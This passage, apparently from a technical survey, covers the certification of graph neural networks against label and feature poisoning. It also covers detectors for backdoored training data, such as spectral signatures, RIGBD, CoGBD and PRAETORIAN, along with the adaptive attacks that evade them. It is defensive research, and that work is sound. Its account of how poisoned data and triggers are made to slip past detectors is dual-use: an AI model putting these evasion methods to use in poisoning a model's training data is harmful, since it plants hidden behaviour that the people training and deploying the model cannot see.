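If $C$ is small enough, every $\alpha_i$ reaches its upper limit, and the prediction becomes a vote of the labelled nodes, each weighted by its similarity to the test node. In this invented example with five labelled nodes, each score is the total similarity to positive nodes minus the total similarity to negative nodes (leaving out the common factor $C$).

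| Similarity to | Node 1 (+) | Node 2 (+) | Node 3 (+) | Node 4 (−) | Node 5 (−) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test node $s$ | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Test node $t$ | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Flipping a label changes the score by twice the similarity. If the attacker flips node 1, the score of $s$ falls from 5 to −5. If the attacker flips node 2 instead, it falls to −1. Either flip changes the class of $s$, but flipping node 3 does not, because the score only falls to 1. For $t$, only flipping node 3 changes the class.

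### Turning training into a list of conditions

With a larger $C$, a flipped label also changes the other nodes' weights, because training readjusts them. An SVM has a convenient property here. Its training problem is convex, so a short list of conditions identifies the solutions exactly. Call $y_i$ times the score of labelled node $i$ its margin. A node with a margin above 1 must have $\alpha_i=0$, a node with a margin below 1 must have $\alpha_i=C$, and only a margin of exactly 1 allows a value in between. In symbols, with the poisoned labels,

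$$\sum_j\tilde y_i\tilde y_j\alpha_jQ_{ij}-1=u_i-v_i,\qquad u_i\alpha_i=0,\qquad v_i(C-\alpha_i)=0,$$

where $u_i\ge0$ is the amount by which the margin exceeds 1 and $v_i\ge0$ the amount by which it falls short. Sabanayagam and colleagues put these conditions in place of the inner training run. The attacker then searches over labels and weights together, and the conditions exclude any weights that training on those labels would not produce.

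The remaining obstacle is that some unknowns multiply each other, which makes the search slow and unreliable. But each label is either $+1$ or $-1$, so linear inequalities can express the product $z_i=\alpha_i\tilde y_i$ exactly:

$$|z_i|\le\alpha_i,\qquad |z_i-C\tilde y_i|\le C-\alpha_i.$$

Each absolute value stands for two linear inequalities. For example, when $C=1$ and $\alpha_i=0.4$, these inequalities force $z_i$ to be $0.4$ if the label is $+1$ and $-0.4$ if it is $-1$. The same method handles the products of two labels and a weight. Binary variables, which can only be 0 or 1, encode the either-or conditions on $u_i$ and $v_i$.

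The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which every formula is linear but some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial software can solve it and prove that the solution is the best possible. Because no step involved an approximation, the certificate is exact for the SVM and for the infinitely wide network. If the minimum is zero or less, the software returns the labels that achieve it, and these labels are a working attack.

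### One flipped label

Sabanayagam and colleagues certified seven GNN designs and an MLP, an ordinary network that ignores the graph and uses only a node's own features. The GNNs were GCN, SGC, GIN, GraphSAGE, APPNP and two GCNs with skip connections, Skip-PC and Skip-α. APPNP first classifies each node from its own features and then spreads the results along the edges. Skip-PC adds the original features before each aggregation, while Skip-α mixes them in afterwards.

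Most of the tests used graphs reduced to their two largest classes. In the two-class version of Cora-ML, 20 of 1,245 nodes have labels, so a budget of 5% allows one label flip. With that budget, APPNP has a certified accuracy of 79.1%, GraphSAGE 52.8% and the MLP 22.7%. The MLP is also the least accurate model without an attack, which explains part of its low figure. With four flips, none of the models has any certified predictions.

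Sabanayagam and colleagues labelled 20 nodes in each of the six classes of the full Citeseer graph. Flipping one of these 120 labels reduces certified accuracy from 66.0% to 10.7% for the GCN and from 65.3% to 35.3% for SGC. Three flips reduce it to 0% and 0.7%, respectively. These accuracies are much lower than those in most attack experiments, partly because the attacker can choose different labels to flip for each test node.

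### One attack on all nodes at once

A per-node certificate checks separately for each node whether some attack can change its prediction. A real attacker poisons the training data only once, so the same flips must work against all the test nodes. In the invented example above, neither $s$ nor $t$ has a certificate against one flip, since each has a flip that changes its prediction. But no single flip changes both, so at least half of the predictions survive any one-flip attack. A collective certificate accounts for this with a program that maximises the number of test nodes whose predictions change under the same flips, using one extra switch for each test node.

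The table gives collective certified ratios, in per cent, for random samples of 50 test nodes from two-class Cora-ML. Unlike certified accuracy, these ratios include wrong predictions.

| Flipped labels (of 20) | GCN | SGC | APPNP | GraphSAGE | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 89.6 | 80.4 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 55.6 | 63.2 | 62.4 | 56.8 | 44.0 |
| 3 | 46.8 | 49.6 | 45.6 | 48.4 | 40.0 |
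| 4 | 43.6 | 46.0 | 42.8 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 5 | 43.6 | 45.2 | 42.0 | 42.4 | 37.6 |
| 6 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 38.8 | 37.6 | 34.4 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 0.4 | 12.0 | 17.2 |

With four flips, the per-node certificate guarantees no predictions, but the collective one still guarantees that more than 40% of each GNN's predictions in the table will not change. All the designs also show a plateau. The second flip lowers the GCN's guaranteed share by 31 points, but the fourth, fifth and sixth together lower it by only five. Sabanayagam and colleagues did not expect the plateau and do not settle its cause. Making a synthetic graph denser can produce a plateau, but the MLP, which uses no graph, has one too, so the graph cannot be the whole explanation.

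The height of the plateau suggests that a few flips may be enough for the attacker to push the whole model towards one class. Every node that the model had placed in the other class then changes, while the rest stay the same. If the classes are of similar size, somewhat less than half of the predictions remain unchanged. More flips achieve little until there are enough to reverse both classes at once. This explanation fits Polblogs, the network of political blogs, where the GCN's certified ratio stays at 42.0% for every budget from 15% to 30%. SGC starts far more robust there but ends at almost the same level. The explanation fits two-class Citeseer less well, where the GCN's ratio falls from 41.6% to 21.6% over the same range. Comparing the plateaus with the share of nodes in the smaller predicted class would be an easy test.

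### No ranking holds on every graph

The next table shows each design's average rank in the collective results, across budgets from 5% to 50%. An average rank of 1 would mean the design was the most robust at every budget. The synthetic graphs have 200 nodes and more edges within classes than between them. Each class's node features are drawn from its own bell-shaped distribution.

| Design | Cora-ML (two classes) | Citeseer (two classes) | Synthetic |
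|---|---|---|---|
| SGC | 1.86 | 6.71 | 2.86 |
| GCN with Skip-PC | 3.75 | 3.00 | 3.71 |
| GCN with Skip-α | 3.86 | 3.57 | 3.86 |
| GCN | 4.29 | 7.00 | 3.71 |
| GraphSAGE | 4.57 | 2.43 | 5.14 |
| APPNP | 4.86 | 5.86 | 4.43 |
| GIN | 6.00 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| MLP | 6.57 | 4.57 | 6.14 |

SGC is the most robust design on Cora-ML but nearly the least robust on Citeseer, where GraphSAGE and GIN are the most robust. The two datasets are both citation graphs of about the same size, so a user could not have predicted the ranking on one from the ranking on the other.

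The results vary considerably between runs. On Cora-ML with two flips, the standard deviation of the GCN's ratio over five runs is 10.7 percentage points, more than SGC's lead of 7.6. The kernel already averages over initial weights, so this variation must come from which nodes are labelled and which are tested. An exact certificate removes the doubt about stronger attacks, but the estimates are still uncertain because the sample is small, with each of the 50 test nodes accounting for two points.

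Dropping the non-linear function is the change with the best support. SGC, which does this, has a better overall rank than the GCN on all three graphs, although the difference on Citeseer is slight and the GCN is ahead at some budgets. The results are clearest on Polblogs, whose nodes have no features. At a budget of 10%, 89.6% of SGC's predictions on that graph are safe, compared with 42.4% of the GCN's. On the synthetic graphs at 15%, 82.3% of SGC's predictions are safe, compared with 48.0% of the GCN's. SGC usually matches the GCN's clean accuracy on small graphs like these, so the extra robustness may have no downside.

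In these tests, GCNs with skip connections are roughly as robust as the plain GCN, or more so, at one, two and four hidden layers. But designers mostly add skip connections to make deeper networks possible, and Sabanayagam and colleagues found that extra depth either made little difference or reduced robustness. Adding skip connections in order to stack more layers could therefore make a network less robust. The result concerns flipped labels on graphs, so it does not show whether skip connections help an image network learn a trigger.

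### Altered features and backdoors

QPCert, the certificate of Gosch and colleagues, covers an attacker who changes node features but not labels or edges. The attacker may alter every node in a set $U$, but may change each feature by at most a small amount $\delta$. QPCert also covers limits on the total change to a node. The four settings differ in which nodes belong to $U$ and in whether the attacker also controls the test node.

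| Setting | Features open to attack in training | Test node |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned labelled nodes | Some or all labelled nodes | Unchanged |
| Poisoned unlabelled nodes | Some unlabelled nodes | May be among the altered nodes |
| Backdoor through labelled nodes | Some or all labelled nodes | Altered |
| Backdoor through unlabelled nodes | Some unlabelled nodes | Altered |

Poisoning unlabelled nodes can affect a GNN because it uses their features when it aggregates neighbours during training. In the two backdoor settings, the test node joins the graph after training, and its trigger can be any change of up to $\delta$ per feature. The certificate therefore covers every trigger within that limit, including a different one for each node.

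This certificate is not exact. Features enter the kernel only through dot products between nodes, so Gosch and colleagues first calculate how far each dot product can move. For two different nodes with $d$ features each, it changes by at most

$$\delta\|x_j\|_1\,[i\in U]+\delta\|x_i\|_1\,[j\in U]+\delta^2d\,[i,j\in U],$$

where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of a node's absolute feature values and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Take nodes with features $(1,0,1)$ and $(1,1,0)$, whose dot product is 1, and let $\delta=0.1$. If the attacker controls both nodes, the formula gives a range from 0.57 to 1.43. The attacker can reach 1.43 by raising every feature, but the lowest value that any attack can reach is 0.59.

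A second, larger source of slack is that the program lets every entry of $Q$ move freely within its own range, whereas a real change to one node's features moves all of that node's entries together. The program may therefore find an "attack" that no set of features could produce. Flipped labels don't cause this problem because they change only the signs and leave $Q$ the same. When Gosch and colleagues compared the certificate with a real attack on the synthetic graphs, they found it tight for small changes and increasingly loose for larger ones.

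The certificate still guarantees some accuracy on two-class Cora-ML and on Wiki-CS, a graph of Wikipedia articles, when the attacker slightly alters every labelled node. A certificate that allows arbitrary changes to the same nodes could not guarantee any accuracy. All the GNNs also have a higher certified accuracy than the MLP in this setting.

The comparison is harder for the GNNs when only unlabelled nodes are poisoned, because the MLP never sees those nodes in training. Nearly all GNNs still do better than the MLP on the synthetic graphs and two-class Cora-ML when $\delta$ is at most about 0.1. On the full seven-class Cora-ML, only SGC does better than the MLP. On Wiki-CS, the GNNs' certified accuracy can drop sharply when just 2% of the unlabelled nodes are open to attack.

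### Sum aggregation

Gosch and colleagues found that GIN and GraphSAGE had the lowest certified accuracies of all the GNNs they evaluated, in every setting and on every dataset. They point to sum aggregation as the main difference from the other designs. If an attacker raises one feature of each of a node's four neighbours by 0.1, averaging over the neighbours and the node itself passes on a change of 0.08, while summing passes on 0.4.

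This explanation has gaps. A sum also enlarges the genuine signal, so the attacker's share of the total stays the same. GIN does use a sum, but the version of GraphSAGE in the paper's appendix averages the neighbours and then adds the result to the node's own features. The two are alike in not scaling the total back down.

Since the certificate is incomplete, the low figures may also partly reflect looser bounds. Gosch and colleagues warn that SGC, which did especially well, may look more robust because its certificate is tighter. The bounds on single entries of $Q$ can be reached exactly for linear networks, but not for networks with the usual non-linear function. SGC is also more robust than the GCN on several graphs in the exact results for flipped labels, where looseness cannot explain the difference. GIN and GraphSAGE are less consistently weak in those results, since both are near the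 top on Citeseer.

### When more connections help and when they hurt

Gosch and colleagues multiplied the probability of every edge in the synthetic graphs by a constant and measured the effect on a GCN with poisoned unlabelled nodes. More connections improved certified accuracy against small changes but reduced it considerably against large ones. The effect reversed at about $\delta=0.05$, or 5% of the distance between the two classes' average features. SGC and APPNP showed the same reversal.

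A plausible reason is that extra neighbours reduce noise but also let poison reach more nodes. In this test, 24 of the 200 nodes were open to attack. A node with four neighbours, about the average here, has a 60% chance that none of them is among the 24, while a node with eight has a 36% chance. The noise reduction would outweigh the added exposure only if each poisoned node could do little damage.

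Some of this effect could come from the certificate being loose, because its bounds loosen as $\delta$ grows and may loosen faster on dense graphs. But Sabanayagam and colleagues found a similar reversal with their exact certificate. When they gave the graph more influence in a GCN or in APPNP, robustness to flipped labels improved up to intermediate budgets and worsened beyond them. Denser synthetic graphs, and those with a larger share of edges within classes, followed the same pattern. A designer deciding whether to rely more on the graph therefore has to estimate how strong the attacker is.

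APPNP controls this trade-off through the weight each node gives to its own prediction rather than its neighbours'. With poisoned unlabelled nodes, a higher weight reduced certified accuracy for changes smaller than about 0.1 and improved it for larger ones. Gosch and colleagues found no such reversal in the other three attack settings.

### From infinite width to real networks

Both papers calculate all their results for infinitely wide networks. If a finite network's narrowest layer has $w$ units, its output differs from the SVM's by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to $\ln w/\sqrt w$, with a probability that approaches 1 as $w$ grows. Going from 100 units to 10,000 reduces the difference by a factor of five. But nobody has worked out the constants in the formula, so a user cannot check whether a particular network is wide enough for the guarantee to apply.

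A constant kernel also means that the network does not learn new features during training. In Seddik and Seddik's analysis, a backdoor needed a stronger trigger in this case. A network of ordinary width does learn features, so it may be easier to poison than the infinitely wide network that the certificate covers.

Computing time is another limit. The programs are NP-hard, so all known methods for solving them take exponential time in the worst case. A program's size depends mainly on the number of labels. With two classes, a per-node certificate against label flips needs three switches for each label, or 60 for 20 labels. A training set as large as CIFAR-10 would need 150,000 even if it had only two classes. GNNs suit the method because they often learn from a large graph with few labels. Two-class Wiki-CS has 4,660 nodes but only 20 labels, so the method could handle it even though it is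 larger than the full Cora-ML.

On two-class Cora-ML, a per-node certificate against label flips took seconds to minutes to compute, while a collective one took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days. Computation takes longer with more classes. The exact certificate for full Cora-ML would not finish in a reasonable time, so Sabanayagam and colleagues used a relaxed version that lets the attacker choose different flips for each class. This took about 20 minutes per node, and its results on Citeseer were within a point of the exact ones. Certifying a single Cora-ML node against altered features could take up to ten hours.

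The program may be unnecessary for the smallest problems. Sabanayagam and colleagues consider it infeasible to try every combination beyond one or two flips, but there are only 60,460 ways to flip up to six of 20 labels, and an SVM with 20 examples trains in a fraction of a second. The program becomes valuable with more labels, since there are about nine billion ways to flip up to 12 of 40. They also ran the synthetic graphs with 40 labels and found the same order of designs in the per-node results, which is some evidence that the rankings do not depend on having only 20.

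*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) extends exact certification to ensembles. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) again uses mixed-integer programs.

For graphs, the most important gap is that neither certificate lets the attacker add or delete edges. The attacks in the Polblogs comparison and in the adaptive tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues changed edges, so a network with a perfect certificate against flipped labels could still fail both. Gosch and colleagues name edge changes as an open problem. A changed edge alters $S$, which appears several times in the kernel, so its effect is harder to bound than that of a changed feature. The rankings also leave out designs built to withstand false edges, such as the soft median, GNNGuard and HANG. Neither paper derives kernels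 for these designs, which the method needs to compare them with a GCN.

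## How well can poisoned examples be found and removed from training data?

When no certificate applies, as with nearly all image classifiers, a defender can try to remove poisoned examples before the final training run. Most methods first train a model on the suspect data and then examine what it has learned, because this can reveal poison that is hard to see in the data itself.

### Spectral signatures

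Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, first looked for outliers among the pixels of CIFAR-10 images and could not find the backdoored ones. Images of the same class differ so much that a small trigger disappears among the differences. A trained network, however, amplifies the trigger in its internal features, because the trigger predicts the label so well. Their method therefore works on these features:

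1. Train a network on all the data, and take the features of every example in one class from a late layer.
2. Subtract the class's average feature vector $\bar R$ from each example's vector $R(x_i)$.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which the centred vectors vary most.
4. Give each example the score $\left((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\right)^2$.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks the attacker could have added.
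6. Repeat this for every class and retrain from scratch on what is left.

Suppose a class has ten examples with two features each. Four clean examples are at $(0,1)$, four more are at $(0,-1)$, and two poisoned ones are at $(5,0)$. The average is $(1,0)$, so centring moves the clean examples to $(-1,\pm1)$ and the poisoned ones to $(4,0)$. The variance is 4 along the first feature and 0.8 along the second, so $v$ points along the first. Each clean example scores 1 and each poisoned one scores 16. A defender who expects at most two poisoned examples removes the three with the highest scores, which are the two poisoned examples and one clean one.

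If the poisoned examples are at $(1,0)$ instead, the variance along the first feature falls to 0.16, so $v$ switches to the second feature, where the clean examples score 1 and the poisoned ones score 0. The defender then removes three clean examples and keeps all the poisoned ones.

Tran and colleagues prove how far apart the two groups must be for the method to work. Let $\epsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, and suppose neither group's variance exceeds $\sigma^2$ in any direction. If the group averages $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ satisfy

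$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\epsilon},$$

then some cut-off along $v$ misplaces less than a share $\epsilon$ of each group. With $\sigma=1$, the averages must be 7.7 apart if 10% of the class is poisoned and 24.5 apart if 1% is. The rarer the poison, the more it has to stand out. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the first example above the squared distance is 25, short of the required 30, and the method still works.

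In experiments on CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images were enough to make a network misclassify about 90% of triggered images, even when the trigger was a single coloured pixel. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 92% to 93%. After removal and retraining, the error rate on triggered images was within one percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data.

### Clusters and learning speed

Activation clustering also examines one class at a time. According to *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, it checks whether the class's last-layer features form two clusters and, if they do, removes the smaller one. But a clean class can form two clusters too. If the aeroplane class contained many airliners and a few biplanes, the method might remove the biplanes.

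Anti-backdoor learning identifies poisoned examples by how quickly the model learns them. A trigger is usually easier to learn than the appearance of an object such as a frog, so the poisoned images should have an unusually low loss after a few passes over the data. If the model gives a triggered image's label a probability of 95%, the loss is $-\ln 0.95\approx0.05$, whereas a clean image at 40% has a loss of 0.92. The defender sets the lowest-loss examples aside and trains on the rest. In a few final passes, the defender raises the loss on the set-aside examples so that the model unlearns the link between the trigger and the label.

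### Poison that does not stand out

All three methods assume that poisoned examples differ measurably from clean ones, either in their features or in how fast the model learns them. Theory does not guarantee this, and attackers have found several ways to violate the assumption.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images that resemble the target class and never show the trigger. The class contained 100 such images, and the test made detection easier by revealing which class to examine. The method flagged the 135 images with the highest scores, 15% of the class. It found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half of them for only one pair. A random choice of 135 images would have caught about 15 poisoned ones, so the method usually did worse than chance. This would be expected if, as in the second example above, the poisoned images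 lie near the middle of the direction along which the images vary most.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang argue in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that an attacker who wants to lower a model's accuracy and knows the filter can search for the most harmful examples that pass it. The attacker can also place these examples close together, so that they look like an ordinary part of the data.

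Qi and colleagues designed two attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, to reduce the separation between clean and poisoned features. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) describes both attacks as adding the trigger to a set of images but giving only some of them the target label. Because the trigger alone no longer determines the label, the network has to consider it together with the rest of the image, and its features are less likely to split into two groups. This probably also weakens the backdoor, consistent with Khaddaj and colleagues' finding that attacks are less successful when the trigger is hidden.

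The loss-based methods have a different problem when several attackers poison the same dataset. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* applied seven attacks to CIFAR-10 at once, which together altered about 8% of the images, and six to a dataset of German traffic signs. The networks learned all of them with little loss of accuracy on clean images. They learned some triggers faster than natural features and others more slowly, so a method that looks only for fast learning misses the slow ones. One attack, which alters a single pixel, failed on the traffic signs when used alone but succeeded over 90% of the time alongside the others.

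None of the six existing defences in the study coped with this when run with their default settings. Spectral signatures did best on CIFAR-10, but three of the seven attacks still succeeded almost every time, and it failed on the traffic signs. The study's own defence, BaDLoss, records each example's loss after every training pass and compares this history with those of 250 examples known to be clean. It then discards the 40% of the data with the most unusual histories, whether the loss fell quickly or slowly. This reduced the average attack success rate to 8.0% on CIFAR-10 and 10.3% on the traffic signs, compared with 64.5% and 84.3% for the other defences. But with 8% of the images poisoned, discarding 40% removes at most 4,000 poisoned images and at least 16,000 clean ones.

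### How much poison a good detector leaves behind

A detector can look accurate and still miss some poisoned examples and flag many clean ones. If 1% of 50,000 training images are poisoned, a detector that flags 95% of the poisoned images and 5% of the clean ones will miss 25 poisoned images and wrongly flag 2,475 clean ones.

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 500 | 49,500 | 50,000 |
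| Removed | 475 | 2,475 | 2,950 |
| Left for training | 25 | 47,025 | 47,050 |

Only 16% of the removed images are poisoned, because the dataset contained far more clean images than poisoned ones. If the trigger is visible, a person spending ten seconds on each removed image could check them all in about eight hours and put the clean ones back. In a dataset of 400 million images, the same false-alarm rate would leave about 20 million images to check.

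The 25 remaining images might be enough for an attack. The smallest attack in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* altered 25 images of CIFAR-10, and the networks learned it along with the other attacks. Peinemann and colleagues showed that one example can be enough to attack a linear model. Larger datasets don't reduce the danger much. Lukas and Kerschbaum cite a demonstration that 400 poisoned pairs of images and captions were enough to attack CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs.

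An attacker who planned on 500 poisoned images may have used a simple trigger that the network cannot learn from the 25 left after filtering. Published tests tend to use more poisoned examples than the attack needs. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack on models of program code succeeded 100% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%, so 1% was ample, but the result does not show how low the rate could go. The poisoned images that remain are also the ones the detector scored as most like clean images, rather than a random sample, and some may escape because the trigger barely affects the network's features.

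Running the detector again would remove another 2,351 clean images. It would reduce the 25 poisoned images it missed to about one if its mistakes in the two runs were independent, which is unlikely because those images still have whatever property caused it to miss them.

Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that using fewer poisoned examples makes them harder to detect but makes the trained model easier to repair with a little trusted data. On this view, a filter that leaves 25 poisoned examples in the data can still be useful, because the resulting backdoor is easier to remove. This depends on the defender repairing the model even though they have found nothing wrong with it.

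Filtering with spectral signatures discards more clean data than the detector in the table. A defender who correctly expects up to 500 poisoned images removes 750 from each of the ten classes, since any class could be the target. At least 7,000 of the 7,500 removed images are clean. Guessing too low is worse, because enough poisoned images can remain for the attack to work. If there are 500 and the defender expects only 100, removing 150 per class leaves at least 350, and 250 were enough to plant a backdoor in Tran and colleagues' experiments.

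### Random edge dropping on graphs

Newer attacks on graphs have also evaded earlier detectors. In a typical graph backdoor attack, the attacker picks some victim nodes, attaches a few trigger nodes to each and labels the victims as the target class. In GTA, an early subgraph attack, the trigger nodes did not resemble their victims, so a filter called Prune could stop it by deleting edges between dissimilar nodes. UGBA then made the trigger nodes resemble their victims. An outlier detector (OD) could still find many of these trigger nodes, until an attack called DPGBA trained its own to look like ordinary nodes of the graph.

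Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, proposed to ignore what the trigger looks like and test what it does. If a victim's prediction depends on its trigger, cutting the edge to the trigger should change the prediction sharply. Trying every edge separately would be slow on dense graphs, and it fails when two edges connect the victim to the trigger, since cutting one leaves the other. Their method, RIGBD, therefore deletes every edge in the graph with probability $\beta$, does this $K$ times, and adds up the changes in each node's prediction:

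$$s(i)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}(p_i,\,p_i^{k}).$$

Here $p_i$ holds the class probabilities for node $i$ on the full graph, $p_i^k$ holds those after the $k$-th round of deletions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. With two classes, a round in which a victim's probability for the target class drops from 95% to 10% adds 1.99 to its score. If a clean node's probability for its main class drops from 95% to 90%, the round adds 0.017. With $\beta=0.5$ and two edges to the trigger, each round has a 25% chance of deleting both, so the chance of deleting both in at least one of 20 rounds is 99.7%.

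During this test, the network classifies each node from its neighbours alone. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about how features are distributed, random deletion then leaves a clean node's expected input to each layer unchanged. The input can still vary widely in any single round. For example, a clean node with only two neighbours, from different classes, can switch class whenever it loses one of them, so false alarms are likely to be more common in sparse graphs.

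RIGBD keeps the nodes it flags and trains the model to be less confident in the target class on those nodes, much like the last step of anti-backdoor learning. It does this because removing the triggers from the training data does not fully stop the attack. Zhang and colleagues removed all the DPGBA triggers, trained a GCN on the clean graph and then applied the triggers at test time. On Cora the attack still succeeded 34.7% of the time, against 14.3% for a random choice of class, because the triggers imitate real neighbours from the target class. No cleaning of the training data can prevent this, since the model has no planted backdoor and the attack has become an evasion attack.

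### Triggers in the features

RIGBD works only if the trigger is connected to the victim node by an edge. SPEAR, a 2025 attack, changes a few of the victim's own features without changing any edges. In a citation network, where the features come from a paper's words, an attacker could in principle do something similar by adding words to a paper.

Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, found that dropping edges around a node changed its prediction no more for SPEAR's victims than for clean nodes. The table averages the attack success rates they reported over four graphs (Cora, Pubmed, the Flickr photo network and OGB-arxiv, a citation graph of about 170,000 papers). CoGBD is their own defence.

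| Defence | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GCN) | 97.5 | 99.3 | 98.1 | 96.7 |
| RGCN | 96.7 | 92.4 | 97.9 | 94.6 |
| GNNGuard | 17.7 | 31.8 | 93.8 | 66.3 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 31.8 | 40.7 | 85.5 | 76.3 |
| Prune | 10.6 | 97.3 | 38.3 | 97.4 |
| OD | 24.9 | 5.9 | 97.5 | 88.1 |
| RIGBD | 3.0 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 87.2 |
| CoGBD | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

Prune fails against UGBA, the outlier detector fails against DPGBA, and RIGBD fails against SPEAR. With RIGBD in place, SPEAR still succeeded 62.3% to 99.99% of the time, depending on the graph. The two robust architectures, RGCN and GNNGuard, do no better overall. RGCN hardly weakens any of the attacks, and GNNGuard helps mostly against the older ones.

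CoGBD looks for nodes that don't fit their surroundings. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses the graph and then reconstructs it. If $x_i$ is a node's feature vector and $m_i$ the combined features of its neighbours, the node's score is

$$e_i=\|x_i-\hat x_i\|^2+\alpha\|m_i-\hat m_i\|^2+\beta\|x_i-\hat m_i\|^2,$$

where the hats mark reconstructions and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are now weights that the defender sets. The last term is large when a node differs from what the network expects of its neighbourhood. CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the highest scores. It disconnects flagged nodes that have no label, which are probably trigger nodes, and trains the model away from the labels of the others.

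Cosine similarity between a node and its neighbourhood distinguishes SPEAR's victims from clean nodes much better on OGB-arxiv than on Flickr. On OGB-arxiv, it averages 0.81 for clean nodes and 0.09 for victims, while on Flickr the averages are 0.32 and 0.31. SPEAR's success rate on Flickr still fell to 0%, so the autoencoder must detect more than this similarity.

Pan and colleagues also offer a proof that every effective backdoor lowers a victim's similarity to its neighbours. The proof assumes that moving a victim towards the target class moves it away from its neighbours. This is reasonable when the attacker has relabelled a node from another class. In a clean-label attack, however, the victim already belongs to the target class, as do most of its neighbours in most citation networks, so moving it towards that class could make it more similar to them. All four attacks in the table relabel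 their victims and predate CoGBD, so none was designed to evade it. Prune, the outlier detector and RIGBD also looked strong until someone designed an attack to evade them.

### Correlation and influence

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, argue that a trigger must outweigh a victim node's clean neighbours to change its prediction, which takes either many trigger nodes acting together or a few with a lot of influence. Their defence, PRAETORIAN, has a score for each case. The correlation score measures how well an autoencoder can reconstruct a node's features from the surrounding nodes when those features are hidden. The influence score measures how much the predictions for the node's neighbours change when its features are hidden.

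PRAETORIAN's correlation score treats low reconstruction error as suspicious, whereas CoGBD treats high error as suspicious. Both can work because their autoencoders have different tasks. PRAETORIAN's predicts features that are hidden from it, and a trigger pattern that recurs hundreds of times is easy to memorise. CoGBD's compresses features it is given, and an unusual combination of node and neighbours compresses badly. Whether a high or low error suggests poisoning therefore depends on the autoencoder's task, and an attacker who changes how often a pattern repeats may affect the two scores in opposite ways.

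Each score stops an attack that the other misses. With only the correlation score, GTA still succeeded 96.0% of the time on OGB-arxiv, and with only the influence score, DPGBA succeeded 92.7% of the time. With both scores, neither attack succeeded. Averaged over four attacks and four graphs, PRAETORIAN found 94.6% of the victims, and 98.5% of the nodes it flagged as victims really were. The attack success rate fell from 85.0% to 0.55%, and clean accuracy was 0.6 points lower than on a clean graph.

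These detection rates are about as good as those in the 50,000-image example, with far fewer false alarms. But when Yang and colleagues only removed the detected nodes and retrained the model, the attacks still succeeded 66.1% of the time on average. Some of these successes must come from triggers that work even on clean models, as Zhang and colleagues observed. Missed nodes may account for some of the rest, since ten victims are enough to plant a backdoor in Cora with a 94% success rate. Most of the reduction in attack success came from training the model away from the detected victims and trigger nodes.

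Yang and colleagues also attacked their own defence. In one attempt, each trigger was a single node, which leaves no correlation to find, and all victims already belonged to the target class, which reduces the visible influence. On Cora, PRAETORIAN found only 28% of the ten victims, but it still cut the attack's success rate from 53.7% to 18.1%. Using more victims made the attack easier to detect, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to accept a weaker attack, as Lukas and Kerschbaum would predict. Yang and colleagues adapted UGBA and DPGBA for this test because published attacks designed from the start to be clean-label had no public code. A purpose-built attack might do better.

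In another attempt, they added heavy random noise to the trigger nodes. On Cora, the attack then needed many victims or large triggers to reach an 80% success rate, which lowered clean accuracy by at least ten points. In the corresponding test on Pubmed, clean accuracy fell by as little as two points, although the paper's abstract presents the larger loss as a general consequence of evading the defence. An attacker with full knowledge of the defence failed to get the backdoor through, but the triggers also harmed predictions for untouched nodes. Clean accuracy on Cora ended at 68.1% with the defence, about 15 points below normal.

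### Conflicting results for RIGBD

The two papers differ on how well RIGBD works. The table shows attack success rates with RIGBD in place, and the last column gives the number of victims in the two experiments.

| Attack and graph | Pan and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA on Cora | 9.7 | 57.7 | 40 and 10 |
| UGBA on Pubmed | 11.8 | 95.5 | 160 and 40 |
| DPGBA on Flickr | 9.8 | 85.7 | 160 and 160 |
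| GTA on OGB-arxiv | 0.0 | 94.6 | 565 and 565 |
| UGBA on OGB-arxiv | 0.0 | 0.0 | 565 and 565 |

Yang and colleagues attribute RIGBD's poor results to its sensitivity to attack strength. When they reduced the number of victims from 40 to 10 and changed one other setting, UGBA's success rate against RIGBD rose from 0.4% to 92.4%. This sensitivity could explain the results on Cora and Pubmed. On Flickr and OGB-arxiv, however, both papers used the same number of victims and three-node triggers, so the cause must be other attack settings or how each team tuned RIGBD. Both teams were comparing RIGBD with a method of their own. The near-zero figures for CoGBD and PRAETORIAN deserve the same caution until a third party runs all the defences on the same poisoned graphs.

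### The price of cleaning

A detector that looks for unusual examples will tend to raise false alarms on rare clean ones, such as an uncommon traffic sign or a paper that cites work from another field. If a filter removes 5% of all clean images but 40% of a group of 100, the model has only 60 images from that group to learn from, and overall accuracy hardly changes.

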